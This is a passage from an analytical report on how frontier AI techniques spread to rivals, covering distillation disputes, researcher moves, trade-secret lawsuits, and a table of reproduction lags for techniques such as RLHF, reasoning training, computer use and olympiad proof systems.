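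Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples. But other groups' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested to him that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without them. DAPO's maths scores support this view, since they came from reinforcement learning alone. They show that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's reasoning traces, though it may still have used some. DeepSeek's denial also covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, and doesn't rule out that it used American models for other kinds of training data.

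At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation to American officials as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They were open to acting against cases of intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself and says AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, so the dispute is over distilling another company's models without permission.

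The American companies can also be accused of using others' work without permission. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces twelve copyright cases in New York. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained its models on data from DeepSeek's models, but it offers no evidence.

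### What Chinese documents show

For its November 2026 story, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It concluded that the use of American models' outputs had grown from academic experiments into mainstream industrial practice. Companies had developed software to automate the work, and specialists were preparing the training material.

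The examples are fairly ordinary. One is the Shanghai team's bilingual dataset from o1. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then training a smaller model on them to do the planning. Because all three groups published what they did, these examples are better evidence of distillation than an accuser's count of suspicious accounts. But they show small models improving at one skill, which is far from copying Claude or GPT-5.

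Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but Reuters found none that instructs companies to distil American models. Chinese developers have recently asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of training data.

Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI developers. An American official said the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

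### How large is the effect?

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 White House memo that distilled models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost but don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes the first claim, and Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports the second.

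Epoch AI tried to quantify the benefit, starting with DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Sizes are the number of parameters a model uses for each token, and scores are percentages.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
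| Distilled Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The quality of the copy depends on the test. The smallest student scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME. By Epoch AI's estimates, distillation seems to save several times the original training compute on GPQA and hundreds of times or more on MATH. The table understates how much smaller the students are than R1, because it leaves out most of R1's 671 billion parameters.

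This evidence is stronger than Epoch AI thought, because DeepSeek's student models learned from R1's text and not from its full probabilities, which an outsider couldn't get. A footnote in Epoch AI's essay says that they learned from the probabilities, but Muennighoff and colleagues say that DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning, and DeepSeek's report describes the same thing. Anyone with 800,000 of R1's solutions could therefore have trained the students in the same way.

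For a broader range of skills, Epoch AI used rougher comparisons. Olmo 3 came close to Qwen 3 with far fewer training tokens, and distillation was one of several reasons. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they come from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. From these cases, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less compute. It doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, which is roughly how far behind in compute many Chinese and open developers are. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

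Copying from outputs requires comparatively little data. Epoch AI estimates that R1's 800,000 solutions contain about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax's alleged exchanges with Claude contain perhaps 100 billion.

Epoch AI also argues that a distilled model still needs reinforcement learning, because a model typically has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well in many settings, and another model's answers can't provide that. Javaheri and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their best student models were trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost all of their comparisons.

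DeepSeek found the opposite. Its 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 26 points higher on AIME after training on R1's outputs than after reinforcement learning. The results probably differ because the teachers did. Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a teacher with 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's students learned from a model at least twenty times their size. Copying helps a developer most when it is far behind, and helps less as its model approaches the teacher. A company that wants to overtake the leading models has to run its own reinforcement learning, with its own problems, automatic checks and chips.

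## How much knowledge moves with staff and informal talk?

Training on a model's outputs copies its behaviour without revealing how its developer produced it. A company can learn about the method more directly by hiring one of the developer's researchers, and anyone can learn about it from friends there who talk about their work. Both happen often in AI, but it is hard to tell what knowledge was passed on, because job announcements name the person and the new employer without describing what the person knows.

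### What authors leave out of papers

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words, such as a feel for which bumps in a training graph mean trouble. AI researchers also have plenty of unpublished knowledge that they could easily write down, such as which experiments failed, which settings work, and how to keep a training run going on thousands of chips.

For example, DeepSeek used a looser clipping limit for R1 but left it out of its first report. A former employee could have explained it in a sentence, but DAPO's developers had to find their own fix by experiment.

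Knowing what failed can save even more work. Suppose a training recipe has five choices with four options each, or 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible recipes. A new colleague who can rule out two options for each choice cuts that to 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. No team tests every combination, but experiments are expensive, and according to Epoch AI they take up most of AI companies' spending on compute. MiniMax and Z.AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they learn from competitors hasn't let them skip this stage.

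Papers leave out details for reasons other than secrecy. Space is limited, reviewers tend to be more interested in successes, and many settings suit only one company's software and chips. Researchers may not know which of their many small choices mattered. DeepSeek's report was more informative than most because it listed unsuccessful attempts.

### Researchers who changed companies

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. They included Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's lead author, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led OpenAI's work on scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with more parameters, data and compute). Brown and another founder, Dario Amodei, had also co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences that InstructGPT's training later built on. But all of this work was public, so any reader of the papers could have tried what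 Anthropic did with it, though Anthropic had people who had done it before.

In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been training large models on too little text for their size. Buck says in a Redwood Research post, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, that people at both OpenAI and Anthropic knew this before the paper came out, but he doesn't say how they learned it. Anthropic's founders may have brought part of the answer from OpenAI, or the two companies may have worked it out separately.

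Mistral's founders had also worked on language models at established labs. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, where he co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, while Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where they had worked on the first Llama model. They founded the company in spring 2023 and released Mistral 7B that September. Beginners would have had trouble training a competitive model in about five months, so the founders' experience almost certainly helped. However, Meta had described Llama's design in a paper, and outsiders can't trace any unpublished technique in Mistral 7B to a founder's former employer.

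The moves most relevant to reasoning models came in mid-2025, when Meta recruited heavily for its new Superintelligence Labs. At least five of the 21 people OpenAI lists as foundational contributors to o1 went there: Trapit Bansal, Hongyu Ren, Shengjia Zhao, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung. In a staff memo that soon reached the press, Mark Zuckerberg credited Bansal with pioneering reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

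Meta could learn the outline of such a method without hiring anyone, because DeepSeek had published one in January. The recruits could have added what DeepSeek's report lacked, such as how OpenAI chose its training problems or what it had tried and dropped. They could also have known about work done after o1. Outsiders wouldn't be able to see any of this, and a better Meta model wouldn't prove that the recruits had shared such knowledge, since Meta was also buying more chips and hiring from other companies. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that the results of the hiring spree were still to be seen.

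Researchers also return to former employers. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz went back to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that Zoph and Metz had helped to found. They knew OpenAI's methods and had since seen how another company worked. There is no public information on what knowledge from Thinking Machines they could use at OpenAI, legally or practically.

Epoch AI similarly finds that researchers across the industry move from rich companies to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but also the other way, especially from universities into large companies. Rich companies can also attract staff with higher pay. By Epoch AI's figures, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for living costs. Staff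 moves therefore spread techniques without necessarily helping weaker developers catch up.

### xAI's lawsuits

Court cases are one of the few places where companies have to say what they think a departing employee took. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former researcher, and a month later it sued OpenAI, which had offered him a job. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, summarises the allegations. Eight engineers and executives left xAI for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. According to xAI, Li uploaded the company's entire source code to a personal cloud account, another engineer copied code and internal documents to his own device, and an OpenAI recruiter kept in touch with departing staff through the encrypted app Signal. Li denies wrongdoing.

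Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026. She found that even if xAI's account of its former employees was true, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI encouraged them to take anything or received or used what they took. Early in the separate case against Li, xAI had obtained a court order keeping him from starting at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its material, and OpenAI then withdrew its job offer. Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI's success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI, since he couldn't have used xAI's secrets at a company where he never worked.

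xAI tried again with an amended complaint, and Lin dismissed that too on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. The new version relied partly on OpenAI's interest in Li's past projects. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her concern that employers could otherwise be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". That sort of question is also an easy way for know-how to move, and it is a normal part of hiring.

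OpenAI is seeking $1 million in legal fees (Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026)). In August xAI asked a federal appeals court to revive its case against OpenAI, arguing that Lin had misapplied the law and discounted allegations from former xAI employees (MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026)). Its suit against Li was still pending in June (Konduparty, 2026).

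If xAI wins the appeal, it will still have to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. In older cases, a copied product might contain the same odd bugs as the original, but a language model reveals much less about the code and training behind it. Plaintiffs can also cite the speed of a rival's progress as evidence. When former employees of the self-driving company WeRide started a rival, it demonstrated advanced driving within ten weeks of one of them leaving WeRide. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed this independently in that time, and a federal court granted a preliminary injunction.

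In AI, the speed of a company's progress would be a poor guide to whether it got knowledge from a rival. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is right, it looks like a stronger case than WeRide's. But Anthropic may have had most of the pieces already, and a public announcement can prompt a company to finish work it had neglected.

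More of these lawsuits are likely. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers say that AI companies are turning to trade-secret claims because they have few other legal protections and compete fiercely for engineers. Not all of the cases concern AI methods, but even those that don't can show how freely staff move. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026 over consumer hardware, and OpenAI countersued in November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports OpenAI's statement that 400 people have moved to it from Apple, and its allegation that one of them stayed six months and then took OpenAI's device plans back to Apple.

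### California and Britain

California's courts refuse to enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar people from working for a competitor after they leave. They also reject the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, under which a company in some other states can argue that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use its secrets. Beck Reed Riden explains that in California, neither merely possessing a trade secret nor the prospect of using it later is misappropriation. A researcher can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, provided they don't take or disclose anything secret, and they will still remember what failed.

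Google DeepMind, which is based in London, can do more to delay a researcher's move to a rival. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company had held some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year, and paid them while they waited. A year is nearly three times the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1. By then, much of what a researcher knew about particular settings would be out of date or public, though their general skill at training models would still be useful.

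This difference in law could allow a useful comparison, but nobody appears to have measured whether DeepMind's techniques leak more slowly from London than from its California offices. Any such study would have to account for the two groups sharing code and talking to each other.

### What is inside information worth?

Buck, of Redwood Research, imagines choosing between a job at a frontier developer, with all the private information that comes with it, and staying outside with a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if *n* were 2.5.

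He reached this number by judgement, as a single figure covering what insiders know about safety work, what models can do, and algorithms and architecture. The AI company staff he asked had a similar median view, but he didn't carry out a proper survey and says he isn't very sure of the result.

The 2.5-month figure estimates how useful the information is for safety, averaged over all kinds of information, much of which is public anyway. It doesn't measure how long a secret takes to get out. Buck says OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, and a crystal ball with a range of 2.5 months would have missed it for most of that time. He thinks algorithms and architecture have been the least important kind of information for safety, though an engineer at a rival company would care about them much more.

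The 2.5 months is also what remains after a good deal of informal leakage, because the comparison starts from Buck's own position and he is unusually well informed. He talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time. Those he knows through AI safety mostly tell him things their employers would approve of, but others occasionally volunteer what look like important secrets, and he often gets "great gossip" about one company from friends at another. Someone without such friends would presumably need a crystal ball that sees further ahead.

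Even so, he gives one example of valuable knowledge about what doesn't work. He thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up multi-step reinforcement learning for agents wouldn't be enough for massive gains in capability. A rival who heard this over dinner could have saved a lot of compute.

### How the RAND workshop rated people

Security specialists also see people as a weak point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts which ways of obtaining a developer's secrets were feasible for attackers of different strengths. The experts judged methods that work through people highly feasible at every level, even for the weakest attacker, who was roughly one person with some security expertise, a few days and $1,000. Those at a workshop in May 2025 consistently named these methods as their top concern.

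Two of these methods are new to RAND's framework, which earlier researchers designed for protecting model weights. One is the risk from former employees, who may not realise that something they know is secret. The other is elicitation, in which somebody steers a friendly conversation at a conference or dinner towards what they want to find out.

These ratings describe what could happen, not how often it does. Only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research, while three specialised in human intelligence attacks and most of the others in some branch of security. The group was therefore well placed to imagine a leak but less able to judge what a rival could do with it. RAND's example of a former employee is a man indicted in 2025, accused of uploading his employer's technical files before he left to start a company. This example is also of limited help, because it involves copying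 files rather than remembering how a training run went.

### Older industries and Silicon Valley

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals typically knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the product or process worked within about a year. The information spread through channels that included staff moves, informal networks of engineers, suppliers, customers, patents and taking products apart.

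The 14 months from the first Q* reports to R1 fit Mansfield's figures well, though the 130 days from o1-preview to R1 do not. But his figures are averages of what managers remembered, and he measured when rivals had the information rather than when they had a competing product. DeepSeek may also never have learned OpenAI's actual method.

Almeida and Kogut (1999) followed patent citations and the careers of semiconductor inventors, and found that engineers who changed firms helped to spread knowledge within Silicon Valley. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that the state's law on non-competes plays a part.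 But outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than other Americans, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

Many AI techniques are never patented, so the same approach would miss much of what matters. A large flow of knowledge also doesn't necessarily close a gap between companies. Epoch AI cites an estimate that when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2–3%, but it doubts that such spillovers could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Even a company that learned a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it.

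### DeepSeek's home-grown staff

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a company doesn't need a rival's former employees. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution. DeepSeek also developed GRPO itself and published it before o1-preview came out.

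Career records can't rule out informal contact. Some of DeepSeek's authors had spent time in the United States, and one well-placed friend may be enough to pass on an idea. But time at an American university doesn't give someone the knowledge they would get from working on OpenAI's reasoning team, and OpenAI had already announced that large-scale reinforcement learning worked. DeepSeek could find many of the remaining details by experiment, and its failures with small models suggest that it had to.

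In an earlier case from biology, DeepMind showed in late 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins very accurately, but it described the design only in outline. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold without seeing AlphaFold 2's detailed architecture or training innovations, which DeepMind published on the day RoseTTAFold came out. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%.

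## How long did each technique take to reach the open, and why do the times differ?

Hugging Face copied OpenAI's Deep Research in two days, DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1-preview by 130 days, and RoseTTAFold followed AlphaFold 2 by seven months. These intervals are hard to compare because Hugging Face published software that ran on one of OpenAI's models, while DeepSeek had to train a model. The table below uses the same rules to measure the interval for seven techniques.

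The reproduction lag is the time from when a frontier developer first shows the technique working in public, in a paper, product or announcement, to when outsiders can first get a working version, as prompts, code or weights. Rumours and older academic work that contained the idea don't count as the start. The open version doesn't have to match the original's score. The last column gives the difference between their scores, in percentage points, on the same test.

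| Technique | First shown | First working open version | Lag | Open version's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Google, January 2022 | Prompts, in the same paper | None | 52.5 behind on GSM8K (UL2 against PaLM) |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | InstructGPT paper, 4 March 2022 | Weights (StableVicuna), April 2023 | About 14 months | No shared test |
| Reasoning reinforcement learning | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Weights (R1), 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 0.6 ahead of December's o1 on AIME 2024 |
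| Computer use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Weights (UI-TARS), January 2025 | About 3 months | 2.6 ahead on OSWorld |
| Web research agent | Deep Research, 2 February 2025 | Code (Hugging Face), 4 February 2025 | 2 days | 12.2 behind on GAIA |
| Tool calls inside reasoning | o3, 16 April 2025 | Weights (gpt-oss), 5 August 2025 | 111 days | 0.5 behind on AIME 2025 |
| Gold-medal proofs | OpenAI, 19 July 2025 | Prompts and code for closed models, July 2025 | At most 12 days | Level with Google on IMO 2025 (5 of 6 problems) |
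| Gold-medal proofs | as above | Weights (DeepSeekMath-V2), 27 November 2025 | 131 days | 3.8 behind Google on IMO-ProofBench Advanced |
| Gold-medal proofs | as above | Weights, training data and code (Nemotron), September 2026 | About 14 months | No shared test |

Four techniques that first appeared in 2024 or 2025 reached open weights in three to four and a half months. The cases have little in common, so the similar times don't necessarily reflect a general rule.

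### InstructGPT and the first open chat models

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). StableVicuna, which Stability AI presented as the first large open chatbot trained with RLHF, came out in April 2023, 14 months after InstructGPT. Secrecy can't explain the delay, because OpenAI had published the whole procedure.

Outsiders lacked a good model to train, since even OPT-175B barely matched GPT-3. Meta released LLaMA, a much stronger base model for its size, to researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked about a week later. StableVicuna, built on LLaMA, followed within two months. Training it also required a large set of human judgements, which Stability AI took from collections already published by others, including Anthropic.

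Motivation may have mattered too. ChatGPT, released by OpenAI on 30 November 2022, showed the public what this kind of training could do for a chatbot. The lag from that date is only five months. As a shortcut, some developers fine-tuned LLaMA on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Stability AI built the first open RLHF chatbot on one of the resulting models, Vicuna, so that chatbot was partly distilled from ChatGPT.

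Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, with chat versions and a long account of their RLHF training. In Meta's own tests, human raters preferred the largest chat version to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons and rated another 31.5% as ties.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF to explain why a technique can be worth more than a stolen model. Someone who obtained it before publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on, though they would not have had a finished chatbot. But in 2022, very few outsiders had a language model worth improving.

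### Computer use

In October 2024 Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the ability to operate a computer through its screen. Software sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a click at a particular point or text to type. The software then carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. Anthropic published demonstration code for this loop at the same time, so outsiders had a scaffold from the start. The hard part, recognising a button and working out its position in pixels, depended on the model's weights.

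ByteDance released UI-TARS, a family of open-weight models for the same job, in January 2025. ByteDance reported that UI-TARS scored 24.6% on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real desktop, compared with 22.0% for Claude, when each could take 50 steps. With 15 steps, UI-TARS scored 22.7% and Claude 14.9%. The web has few step-by-step recordings of people using computers, so ByteDance ran hundreds of virtual machines to collect training data.

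Three months is a short time for all this, so ByteDance may well have begun before Anthropic's announcement. The idea was certainly older. CogAgent, an open model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu, was reading screenshots and proposing clicks in December 2023. If CogAgent counts as a working version, an open version came first and the lag is negative. The three months in the table is better evidence of how long Claude led in performance than of how long the technique took to reach the open.

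### Tool calls inside reasoning

OpenAI's o3 can pause its chain of thought to run a search or a Python program, then continue reasoning with the result. ReAct did something similar with a prompt in 2022, but OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and the smaller o4-mini when to use tools. If asked how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, either model might look up utility data, write a forecasting program and then draw a chart.

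The open-weight models came from OpenAI itself. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained them with techniques similar to o3's and taught them to use a browser, a Python tool and any functions a programmer defines. The 111 days in the table therefore reflect when OpenAI chose to release such a model, not how long a competitor would have needed.

The scores are close together partly because the test was too easy. With tools, o3 got 98.4% on AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b got 97.9%, and gpt-oss-20b, a model about a sixth as large, got 98.7%. OpenAI warned at o3's launch that access to a computer makes the test considerably easier. Tools raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 5.4 points on AIME and by 4.1 points, from 14.9% to 19.0%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

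People who had the weights still didn't know everything about how to use them. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) describes published logs in which the model kept calling tools that the testing software didn't provide, such as apply_patch whenever it edited a file. The researchers gave the model no tool definitions and noted which tools it tried to call anyway, then had it call each one by name to recover the expected format. They had to separate the tools it habitually called from names it made up, since it also mentioned more than 170 tool names of one type, most of them in under 2% of samples. Once they defined the three main tools properly, the model stopped using alternative names for them.

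The time in this row depends heavily on which dates are used. In March 2025, a month before o3, the academic project Search-R1 used reinforcement learning to teach small open models to search in the middle of their reasoning. If the standard is a large open model from a developer other than OpenAI, a good candidate is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, nearly seven months after o3. The starting date is also debatable, because Deep Research ran on a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained to browse. Counting from Deep Research's release gives 184 days to gpt-oss.

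### Gold-medal proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Students have to write proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training because a program can't easily check them.

On 19 July 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad (IMO) under the students' rules, without tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Two days later Google DeepMind reported that the official graders had given its model 35 out of 42. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) gave only an outline of the method. The model explored several solutions in parallel, had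 trained with "novel reinforcement learning techniques", and had access to a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems.

Outsiders matched the result that same month without training a model. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used prompts and a checking loop on closed models. The model writes a solution and then gets a second turn to improve it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens is too small for a typical IMO problem. In a separate run, the model acts as a verifier and lists critical errors and gaps. The model then revises its proof, and the loop repeats. The software accepts a proof only after it has passed the verifier five times.

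In the October version of the paper, the loop solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The models had scored between 21% and 38% when the evaluation project MathArena had them choose the best of 32 attempts. Only GPT-5 could have seen the problems, because it came out after the exam. In an independent test by MathArena on a 2025 competition for university students, the loop raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

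An open-weight model took longer to appear. DeepSeek trained a model, the verifier, to check proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They then trained the verifier to predict these scores. It could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting a flaw that wasn't there, so they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems were real.

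They then trained the proof-writing model to criticise its own work as well. If *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score that the model gives itself, and *m* is the meta-verifier's score for the self-criticism, the reward for a properly formatted answer is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Suppose a model writes a proof with a small gap, and the verifier scores it 0.5. If the model describes the gap accurately and also scores the proof 0.5, its reward is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If it claims the proof is perfect, its reward is at most 0.50. If it repairs the gap before finishing and correctly gives the proof full marks, its reward is 1. The model therefore does best by looking for mistakes and fixing them.

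DeepSeekMath-V2 also solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, but under easier conditions. DeepSeek's own experts graded the proofs four months after the exam. The search started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times (4,096 checks before the first revision), and could continue for 16 rounds. Google's system had finished within the students' time limit.

On the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, a test from Google DeepMind, DeepSeek's model scored 61.9% and Google's 65.7%, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. DeepSeek was ahead on the easier half, with 99.0%. Different people graded the two systems, so the 3.8-point gap is not very informative. Still, anyone could now download a model of about this standard. Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, gives its licence as Apache 2.

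The training data and code for such a system became available in 2026. In April, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (*QED-Nano*, 2026) released everything needed to train a 4-billion-parameter proof model that they say approaches Gemini 3 Pro. NVIDIA's Nemotron system received 30 points from the official graders at IMO 2026, one more than a gold medal required. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026) then published its weights, data and code.

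NVIDIA relied heavily on DeepSeek's work. Its search method followed DeepSeekMath-V2's, and a later DeepSeek model wrote the proof attempts from which NVIDIA built 414,890 training examples. NVIDIA dropped DeepSeek's self-criticism term from the reward, which apparently wasn't essential when separate models did the checking. The automatic checks overestimated the total score at about 32 points because they gave substantial credit to two proofs that received only one point each from the official graders.

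### What leaks and what has to be built

The properties RAND identifies explain some of these differences. Chain-of-thought prompting is small enough to fit in a paper's appendix, and it transfers to several companies' models. Huang and Yang's loop also transfers well, having worked with three models from three developers. Outsiders can see a model reason at length or click buttons, so they know what to aim for even when the training is secret.

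But RLHF took 14 months to reach the open, even though it was published in full and transfers to almost any language model. RAND's framework describes how an insight gets out, but a public insight may still be hard to use, so what a copier has to build explains the lags better.

- **A prompt.** Chain-of-thought prompting needed nothing more, and a reader could use it immediately.
- **Code around an existing model.** The copy of Deep Research took two days and the proof-checking loop at most 12. Both depended on somebody else's closed model.
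- **Training data and a training run.** R1, UI-TARS and DeepSeekMath-V2 took between three and four and a half months. Each developer needed suitable problems or recordings, a way to score attempts, and a good base model.
- **A base model that doesn't exist yet.** RLHF had to wait for LLaMA.

The third group also needed a lot of computing power. NVIDIA used 512 of its GB200 chips to fine-tune one version of Nemotron and 1,088 to train another with reinforcement learning. The competition used 4,800 chip-hours, although the system had found all the proofs it submitted within the first 1,464.

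RAND's researchers note that one insight can exist in several forms at once, such as code, documents and its developers' memories. The proof techniques also spread in several forms, each of which became public at a different time.

### Knowing that it can be done

Epoch AI suggests that announcing a breakthrough can itself speed up imitation, because other AI developers then know it is possible and put more effort into it. It calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one the next month.

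In one of Epoch AI's examples, RoseTTAFold's developers knew only that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 went straight from groups of related protein sequences to a structure, used attention, and had a part that handled rotations of the protein consistently. They came close to matching it after a final training run of four weeks on 64 chips. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this run used half as much compute as AlphaFold 2's training. For reasoning models, it estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as many.

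These examples show that people can copy a result from an outline, but not how much the announcement helped. RLHF comes closest to a test, because the method was public for almost nine months before ChatGPT proved its value, and open chatbots followed within five months of ChatGPT. But LLaMA was released in the same five months, which may also explain the open chatbots. OpenAI and Google announced their IMO results two days apart, and ByteDance also reported a strong result, but none of them could have copied the others in that time.

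Epoch AI also argues for a minimum delay of about three months, the time a new training run might take. The table seems consistent with this, since no technique that outsiders had to train into a model reached the open in much less time. But that estimate is realistic for a new base model, and an enhancement technique can use an existing one. DeepSeek already had V3, and the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 took 278 hours, or less than 12 days. This makes the second-hand story that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models in about two weeks more believable. Unless DeepSeek started late, it must have spent most of the 130 days between o1-preview and R1 on other things, such as experiments, failed attempts, data and writing up.

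### The missing techniques

The table includes only techniques that have an open version, because the lag can't be measured until one exists. This biases the lags downwards. Suppose developers introduce ten techniques, and outsiders copy five of them in four months but still haven't copied the other five after two years. A table of successful copies would show a lag of four months, even though half of the techniques had stayed exclusive for at least six times as long.

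Recent techniques have the same problem. A technique that a developer first showed in September 2026 could be in a table compiled in early October only if somebody copied it within weeks. This is why the only 2026 entry is a more open version of a 2025 technique.

The lag can't be measured for a training technique that leaves no visible sign in a model's behaviour, because it has no public starting date. Its developer may use it for years. Developers also choose when to reveal a technique. If they tend to wait until they think competitors are close, the measured lags will be short even if the private lead was long.

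The choice of examples can also make the times look shorter. Self-consistency, "Let's think step by step" and ReAct all had a usable description on the first day, so including them would add three more zeros to the table. An average over all the rows would mostly reflect the choice of techniques.

One of the apparent successes is doubtful. OpenAI's researcher said its IMO model had not relied on a "narrow, task-specific methodology", whereas DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 specifically to write and check proofs. If that description is right, DeepSeek matched the result with a different technique, and OpenAI's own may never have been reproduced. Nine months after the 2025 Olympiad, Qu and colleagues wrote that the training methods behind the proprietary systems were still largely undisclosed.

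## How far behind are open models overall, and how is that measured?

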